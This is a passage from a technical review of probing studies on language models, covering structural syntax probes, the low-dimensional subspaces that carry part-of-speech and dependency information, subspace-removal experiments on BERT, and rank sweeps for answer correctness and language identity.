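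Part of that fall may occur because BERT itself analyzes the sentences less well, since it has never seen the invented words and has to assemble them from unfamiliar pieces. The results therefore don't show how much of the probe's normal accuracy comes from meaning, but they make it likely that some of the 64 dimensions carry information about which words tend to go together.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that how surprising a word was to the language model in its context had little effect on the probes' accuracy. They suggested that probes should perform better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. This is compatible with the result for invented words, although the two seem to conflict, because a surprising real word still has a familiar vector and familiar grammatical patterns, which an invented word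 lacks.

### Structural probes on newer models

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained 64-dimensional structural probes at many points inside six networks. These are the best scores on the development section of the Penn Treebank:

| Model | Vector length | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 768 | 78.8 |
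| GPT-J-6B | 4,096 | 78.3 |
| GPT-2-base | 768 | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | 768 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences | 768 | 9.3 |

GPT-J has about 50 times as many parameters as BERT-base and scores three points lower, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it represents syntax less well. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its vector for an article can't draw on the noun the article belongs to, while BERT's vectors draw on the whole sentence. The limit of 64 dimensions could also lower GPT-J's score more than BERT's, but checking this would require a sweep over the number of dimensions. The polar probe showed a similar pattern, getting the head and type right for 70.2% of words with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B.

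The score for the shuffled model is surprisingly low, no better than chance. A random tree on $n$ words contains each true link with probability $2/n$, which is 9.5% for a sentence of 21 words. Yet Hewitt and Manning got 26.8% from vectors without access to word order or context. Vigneaux and colleagues take the result as evidence that their other findings aren't artefacts of the method. A score this low might instead come from a technical fault, such as a mismatch between words and vectors, and someone should rule that out first.

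They mainly wanted to know which links the probes recover. They calculated the score separately for each of 42 relations and tried to predict it from three quantities: the average distance in the sentence between the two words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of that distance, and how varied the heads are in meaning. For BERT-base, these three explained 74% of the variance between relations. Doubling the typical distance lowered the score by about 17 percentage points, and greater variety among the heads also lowered it. The probes recovered fixed expressions such as "up to" well, but did poorly on clauses introduced by words like "because".

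In the 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues used purpose-built sentences to examine the effect of distance between words. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A separation of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". On natural text, accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, and at a depth of ten the trained probes were about as accurate as the networks' raw vectors alone.

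Even so, the probes were far more accurate overall than the raw vectors or a rule that links neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the failures. Neighbouring words dominate the training data, syntax may not be linearly encoded, and the language models may themselves misrepresent some sentences.

Some of the accuracy of low-rank probes may come from word position rather than syntax, which complicates the count of dimensions. A network has to represent word order for many purposes, and a probe that reads a few directions encoding position can link neighbouring words and recover almost half the tree. Scoring a rank sweep only on links between distant words would help separate the two, as would a sweep on the random network, whose vectors contain word order but nothing learned about syntax.

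Probe results also depend on the layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained a series of structural probes on BERT, each using a weighted mixture of all layers up to a given one. The probes recovered small structures, such as the subject phrase, at earlier layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. A rank sweep at a single layer may therefore combine parts of the tree at different stages of completion.

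Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found that the 64-dimensional space also holds distinctions missing from the trees used in training. They tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each set of test sentences had three versions:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
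- What did she think he ate?

In all three versions, the pronoun before the last verb is one link from that verb in the dependency tree. In every model, and at most layers, the probes put the two words closer together in the "think" version than in the "see" version, and further apart in the "expect" version. The extra word "to" might explain the greater distance with "expect", but it can't explain the smaller distance with "think". Chen and Chin propose that the models represent phases, units of sentence structure in Chomsky's Minimalist theory that dependency trees don't mark.

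The differences were only about 0.1 to 0.3, while the probes' baseline distances were roughly 2 to 3 for words that are one link apart. The probes' error was therefore at least one, several times larger than the effect. A consistent difference could arise because the probe fits "he ate" better than "him eat", a much rarer kind of sequence. To address this, Chen and Chin kept the sentence fixed and replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb with one from another version of the sentence. For 8 of the 13 models, the distances shifted as they predicted in every comparison. This makes a purely superficial explanation less likely, but phases remain one interpretation among several.

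These results don't establish that a model uses these dimensions to predict words. Chen and Chin leave that question open. They cite a 2025 study of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that structural-probe accuracy didn't predict how well a model distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A model may therefore use other dimensions to handle grammar.

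## Finding the smallest subspace that carries a property

Hewitt and Manning read a dimension for syntax off a curve, at the point where it stopped rising. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, replaced this judgement with a rule. Write $D$ for the length of a representation (768 for BERT-base) and $d$ for a smaller number of dimensions. A matrix $\Pi_d$ with $d$ rows and $D$ columns reduces each word's vector $h$ to the $d$ numbers $\Pi_d h$, and a probe predicts the property from those numbers alone. If $A(d)$ is the held-out accuracy of the best such probe, and $A(D)$ is the best accuracy on the full vectors, then the property's dimension is the smallest $d$ for which

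$$A(D) - A(d) \le \alpha$$

They set the tolerance $\alpha$ at 0.05, so a subspace counts as carrying the property if it costs at most five percentage points.

Since gradient descent can't minimise the rank directly, they tried every $d$ from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on. For each $d$, they trained the projection together with an MLP. They ran each setting only once, because restarts had made little difference in early experiments. The tasks were tagging, arc labelling and edge prediction on the Penn Treebank, each with a random-label control task like Hewitt and Liang's.

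A rank cap on a linear probe limits both the directions it reads and the functions it can compute. Hernandez and Andreas wanted to limit only the directions, so they used a linear projection to $d$ dimensions followed by an MLP. If the MLP is flexible enough, a drop in accuracy at small $d$ should reflect how the probed network arranges its vectors rather than the weakness of the probe.

### Does the MLP keep its size?

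The MLP's capacity shrinks along with the subspace. Its input is the projected vector, and Hernandez and Andreas say its one hidden layer "always has the same size as the input layer". With 45 tags, a tagging probe therefore has seven hidden units and 364 weights at $d = 7$, and 256 hidden units and 77,056 weights at $d = 256$.

For tagging, the two limits are in fact the same limit. The whole probe computes

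$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 \Pi_d h))$$

where $W_1$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. The product $W_1\Pi_d$ can be any matrix with $d$ rows and $D$ columns, so this is exactly an MLP of width $d$ on the full vector. The sweep over subspaces is a sweep over hidden width under another name. For tasks about pairs of words the projection does add a restriction. The MLP then has $2d$ inputs and $2d$ hidden units, but it must read both words through the same $d$ directions.

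A narrow hidden layer matters more for the control tasks than for the real ones. It can only make a subspace look worse, so a wider MLP would need at most as many dimensions as the measured $d$, and a low $d$ for a real task can be trusted. A high $d$ for a control task is less reliable, because sorting thousands of word types into arbitrary groups may take many hidden units even if a few directions are enough to tell the words apart. Keeping the hidden layer at, say, 1,024 units for every $d$ would help to show whether the control task needs more dimensions or just more hidden units.

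The dimension of the smallest subspace that carries a property is meaningful only relative to the functions the probe is allowed to compute. Any finite set of distinct vectors stays distinct when projected onto almost any line. A probe of unlimited complexity could therefore identify each vector by its position on that line and predict the property as well as from the full vector, so every property would have dimension one. This problem led Pimentel and colleagues to call for a definition of ease of extraction.

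### Few dimensions for syntax, many for random labels

Each cell gives the accuracy and the number of dimensions for the smallest subspace within the tolerance:

| Representation | Tagging | Tagging control | Arc labelling | Arc control | Edges | Edge control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 93% / 5 | 88% / 256 | 93% / 3 | 40% / 512 | 84% / 13 | 82% / 17 |
| BERT, word embeddings | 81% / 4 | 77% / 26 | 83% / 6 | 47% / 256 | 60% / 13 | 80% / 7 |
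| BERT, layer 4 | 88% / 6 | 80% / 128 | 90% / 5 | 38% / 256 | 77% / 13 | 79% / 10 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 88% / 7 | 75% / 256 | 90% / 5 | 25% / 64 | 81% / 13 | 71% / 12 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85% / 10 | 68% / 256 | 88% / 6 | 20% / 24 | 76% / 20 | 65% / 11 |

At BERT's layer 8, seven dimensions out of 768 are enough to tag 88% of words correctly. The control task on the same layer needs 256 dimensions, or somewhat fewer, to reach 75% accuracy. The exact number is unclear because the sweep has no setting between 128 and 256. Across all the layers of both networks, tagging needs 4 to 10 dimensions, arc labelling 3 to 6, and edge prediction 11 to 21.

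Finding edges took far fewer than the 64 dimensions at which structural probes levelled off. This fits the suspicion that matching every distance in a tree takes more dimensions than finding its edges, although the five-point tolerance must account for some of the difference.

Hernandez and Andreas also trained linear probes at the same values of $d$. They describe these as generally worse than the MLPs and conclude that the subspaces encode the features nonlinearly. This holds for edges, where the linear probes scored 2 to 10 points lower. But for tagging, the two kinds of probe were within a point of each other at every layer, so the low dimension found for tagging does not depend on using an MLP.

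They also conclude that contextual vectors encode linguistic properties better than word embeddings but not more compactly. Their example is tagging, where BERT's embeddings need four dimensions, which give 81% accuracy, and layer 8 needs seven, which give 88%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule measures each layer against its own best score. Layer 8 might well reach 81% in four dimensions or fewer. A fair comparison would count the dimensions each layer needs to reach the same accuracy.

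A relative threshold also gives low dimensions to properties that no probe can decode. On the arc-labelling control, the dimension drops from 256 at BERT's embeddings to 24 at layer 12. This happens because the best score has fallen so far that a probe needs few dimensions to come within five points of it, not because the random labels are encoded more compactly.

Untrained BERT shows the same effect. Its last layer needs only six dimensions for edge prediction, compared with 20 after training, but its accuracy is 36% instead of 76%. For part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network has lower accuracy throughout and needs 14 dimensions at layer 1, compared with five after training. The tagging results are better evidence that training makes the encoding of parts of speech more compact.

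The edge control is the exception to the general pattern, because it needs fewer dimensions than the real task (7 to 12 on the BERT layers in the table). Hernandez and Andreas conjecture that the control is too easy, since it has only three labels and an MLP may find a nonlinear boundary that memorises each word's label. They cite the weaker results of linear probes on this control as support. But on BERT those probes scored only 1 to 5 points lower than the MLPs, a smaller loss than on real edges, so nonlinear memorising can't be the main reason.

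The exception weakens their argument that low dimension is specific to linguistic features, which is based on the high dimensions of the control tasks. The argument holds for tagging and arc labelling, subject to the doubt about hidden width, but not for edges, where an arbitrary rule fits into as small a subspace as syntax does.

### Directions and neurons

A seven-dimensional subspace can involve far more than seven neurons, since each direction can be a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates. To test how many coordinates the probes needed, Hernandez and Andreas trained a 10-dimensional projection with its MLP, then deleted coordinates of BERT's vectors one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt performance least. Tagging stayed accurate with about a third of the coordinates deleted, leaving 512. Arc labelling began to lose some accuracy immediately. Both tasks needed more than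 half of the coordinates to stay within the tolerance.

They note that this greedy search gives only an upper bound, because a smaller set of coordinates might do as well. They also didn't retrain the probe after each deletion, which probably inflates the count further. Even so, the search alone can't explain a gap as large as that between 7 and several hundred, and BERT probably spreads these properties over many neurons.

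### Removing the subspace from BERT

A decoding curve shows what a probe can extract, but BERT might never use the directions the probe found. To test whether it does, Hernandez and Andreas removed some of those directions and looked at BERT's own predictions. They first defined two narrower tasks. One was to tell the four noun tags apart (common or proper, singular or plural), with every other word labelled "N/A", and the other was to do the same for verb tags. At BERT's last layer, the noun task needed four dimensions and the verb task needed three.

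If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one of these subspaces, the edited vector is

$$h' = (I - UU^\top)h$$

This deletes the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. (The paper takes $U$ from the left singular vectors of the projection, but for a matrix with $d$ rows and $D$ columns these have to be the right singular vectors.)

In each test sentence, a noun between the subject and the main verb differed in number from the subject, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay". There were three sets of 13 sentences, each in four versions. Hernandez and Andreas hid either the subject or the main verb, edited the last-layer vector at the hidden position, and used BERT's output layer to predict the missing word from the edited vector.

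Removing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but hardly affected its choice between "is" and "are". Removing the verb subspace had the opposite effect. BERT also still knew which kind of word belonged in each slot:

| Total probability | No edit | Three verb dimensions removed | Four noun dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns in the subject slot | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
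| Verbs in the verb slot | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

This result is stronger than any decoding score because each edit is a control for the other. If deleting a few important directions damaged BERT's predictions in general, each edit would have hurt its predictions of both nouns and verbs.

Hernandez and Andreas repeated the test with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues. INLP trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions that classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. It is meant to remove everything a linear probe could use, whereas the edits above remove one subspace that happens to be sufficient. INLP had the same selective effects but caused more unintended damage. After it removed verb information, the total probability BERT assigned to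 verbs in the verb slot fell from 0.54 to 0.38, so BERT partly lost the distinction between verbs and other words as well.

The experiment provides little evidence about how BERT computes agreement. By the last layer, BERT has already combined the information from the rest of the sentence and is about to turn the vector at the hidden position into a prediction. Deleting the singular–plural directions there interferes with how BERT outputs the answer. Editing the vector at layer 4 or 8 and then running the remaining layers would better test whether BERT uses the same subspace to compute agreement.

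### How the tolerance sets the number

The rule's allowance of five percentage points is generous. On ELMo's first layer, a linear tagging probe scores 97% with the full vectors and 94% with five dimensions, so the rule accepts five dimensions even though the error rate doubles. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe on the same layer lost only 0.2 points, so a strict tolerance would have given a dimension closer to ten.

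The plots in the 2021 paper end each curve at the first $d$ within the tolerance, so they can't show which $d$ a stricter tolerance would give. A later sweep can show this for a different property. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many dimensions a language model uses to encode whether an answer is correct. They gave Qwen2-7B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, and recorded the vector at the last token. They then reduced the vectors to between 1 and 32 dimensions and trained a classifier on the result. Its AUROC was 0.842 in one dimension, 0.929 in 12 and 0.892 in 32.

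Measured against the best score in the sweep, the rule gives these dimensions:

| Tolerance α | Smallest dimension | AUC there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.842 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.894 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.905 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.918 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.924 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.929 |

The dimension found for correctness could be anywhere from 1 to 12, depending on the tolerance the researcher picks. The stricter tolerances are also within the noise, since scores varied between test folds with a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.017. A paper that reports a dimension should therefore show the whole curve, or at least the dimension at several tolerances.

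### Is correctness twelve-dimensional?

Cho and colleagues ran similar sweeps on 11 models and concluded that correctness occupies 2 to 8 dimensions. They consider the peak at 12 consistent with this, given the noise. But the classifier used in these sweeps can't show how many dimensions correctness occupies.

They reduced the vectors with partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels, and then used logistic regression. If $P_k$ is the projection to $k$ dimensions, the classifier's score is

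$$w^\top P_k h + b = (P_k^\top w)^\top h + b$$

For every $k$, the right-hand side depends on $h$ only through the direction $P_k^\top w$. This is the same rank-one limit for yes/no properties, a special case of the class ceiling, which *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) also proves.

The probe that scored 0.929 in "twelve dimensions" is itself one-dimensional, so a single direction is enough to reach that score. The score of 0.842 comes from one particular direction, the first that partial least squares finds. With two classes, this direction is the difference between the average vectors for correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues tested this difference separately, without any projection, and it also scored 0.842.

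Increasing the number of components, $k$, lets the trained direction fit the data more closely, including the noise. With few components, it must stay close to the directions most related to the labels. This restriction matters because Qwen2-7B's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, and two answers to each of 817 questions give only 1,634 examples, so an unrestricted linear classifier could almost certainly fit any set of labels. The direction that scored 0.929 is still available at $k = 32$, so the fall to 0.892 means that training produced a worse one. The number of components therefore works as a regularisation setting, much like the strength of weight decay.

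Cho and colleagues attribute the decline beyond the peak to estimation noise, and their GPT-2 results support this, since the standard deviation across folds rises from 0.003 at one dimension to 0.034 at 32. But the same reasoning applies to the rise before the peak, where the classifier is too tightly restricted. The peak is the best compromise between restriction and noise for a given dataset and procedure, and it moves when these change. In the paper's main sweep, the curve for the same model and questions peaks at 5 dimensions instead of 12, and the curves for three other question sets peak at 2, 3 and 5. A simple check would be to repeat the sweep with different numbers of training questions, because the dimension of a property shouldn't depend on the number of examples.

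Cho and colleagues tried nonlinear classifiers, which can use several directions at once. On Qwen2-7B reduced to eight dimensions, the best of them scored 0.921 and logistic regression scored 0.910, a difference well within the standard deviation across folds of nearly 0.04. These results give little sign that correctness needs more than one direction. However, the eight dimensions were chosen for their linear relation to the labels, so they might leave out a nonlinear pattern that a jointly trained projection and MLP would find.

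The paper bases its causal claim about rank on another sweep, which uses distributed alignment search. This method looks for a $k$-dimensional subspace where swapping its contents between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. On Qwen2-7B it scored 0.909 with one dimension and 0.916 with three, a difference well within the usual noise. The prediction also comes from a classifier trained on stored vectors, so flipping it doesn't show how many dimensions the language model uses when it writes an answer.

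The number of directions an erasure method removes doesn't show how many dimensions carry the property either. One method, RLACE, reduced the AUC on Qwen2-7B from 0.908 to 0.505, about chance, by deleting a single direction. INLP still left an AUC of 0.75 after 32 rounds. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one direction is always enough in principle to erase a yes/no property that a linear probe reads, so erasing it with one direction doesn't show whether the mechanism has one dimension or eight.

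### Language identity after a hundred dimensions

A linear probe for a property with more than two values is not limited to rank one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters represent the language of a text. They used mathematics problems translated into 11 languages, so a linear probe for the language never needs more than ten directions.

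The subspaces were built in two ways. The first uses the differences between the languages' average vectors and can have at most ten dimensions. The second subtracts each problem's average over its translations and finds the main directions in what is left, which allows higher ranks. On one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a rank-10 subspace of the second kind contained 48% of the squared length of the difference between two translations, and a rank-100 subspace contained 74%. Random subspaces of the same sizes contained 0.3% and 2.8%, almost exactly their share of the layer's 3,584 dimensions.

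The random subspace is a weak control here because a network's vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so a subspace can easily capture more than random directions do without being specific to language. Punglia and colleagues also tested the directions of highest variance, found without using the language labels. On two of the four models, at the layers where the language averages captured least, these directions captured slightly more of the translation differences than the averages did.

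They then deleted subspaces of rank 1 to 100 and tested two linear probes. The frozen probe was trained on the original vectors, and the retrained probe was trained on the edited ones. These are the frozen probe's accuracies after the deletion of ten dimensions, where chance is about 9%:

| Model | Language averages | Within-problem differences | Highest variance, no labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
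| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 44% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 30% | 19% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 34% | 49% | 29% | 100% |

Deleting ten dimensions ruined the frozen probe's accuracy on three of the models, and deleting directions built without labels did as much harm as deleting those built from language labels. But a retrained probe never fell below 99.7% accuracy, even after 100 dimensions were deleted. Since ten directions are enough to identify the language and a probe can still identify it without a hundred of them, the models must encode it redundantly. The smallest subspace that carries a property can therefore be one of many that work equally well.

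Edits to the vectors a model computes from its prompt can also be misleading if only one outcome is measured. On Qwen2.5-7B, intervening on a ten-dimensional language subspace raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share written in the question's language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the question's language also fell.

BERT's output layer, like the frozen probe, was trained on unedited vectors, so its errors in the agreement experiment show only that it relies on the three or four deleted directions to choose between singular and plural. Other directions may also carry that information. Hernandez and Andreas didn't retrain a tagger on the edited vectors to check.
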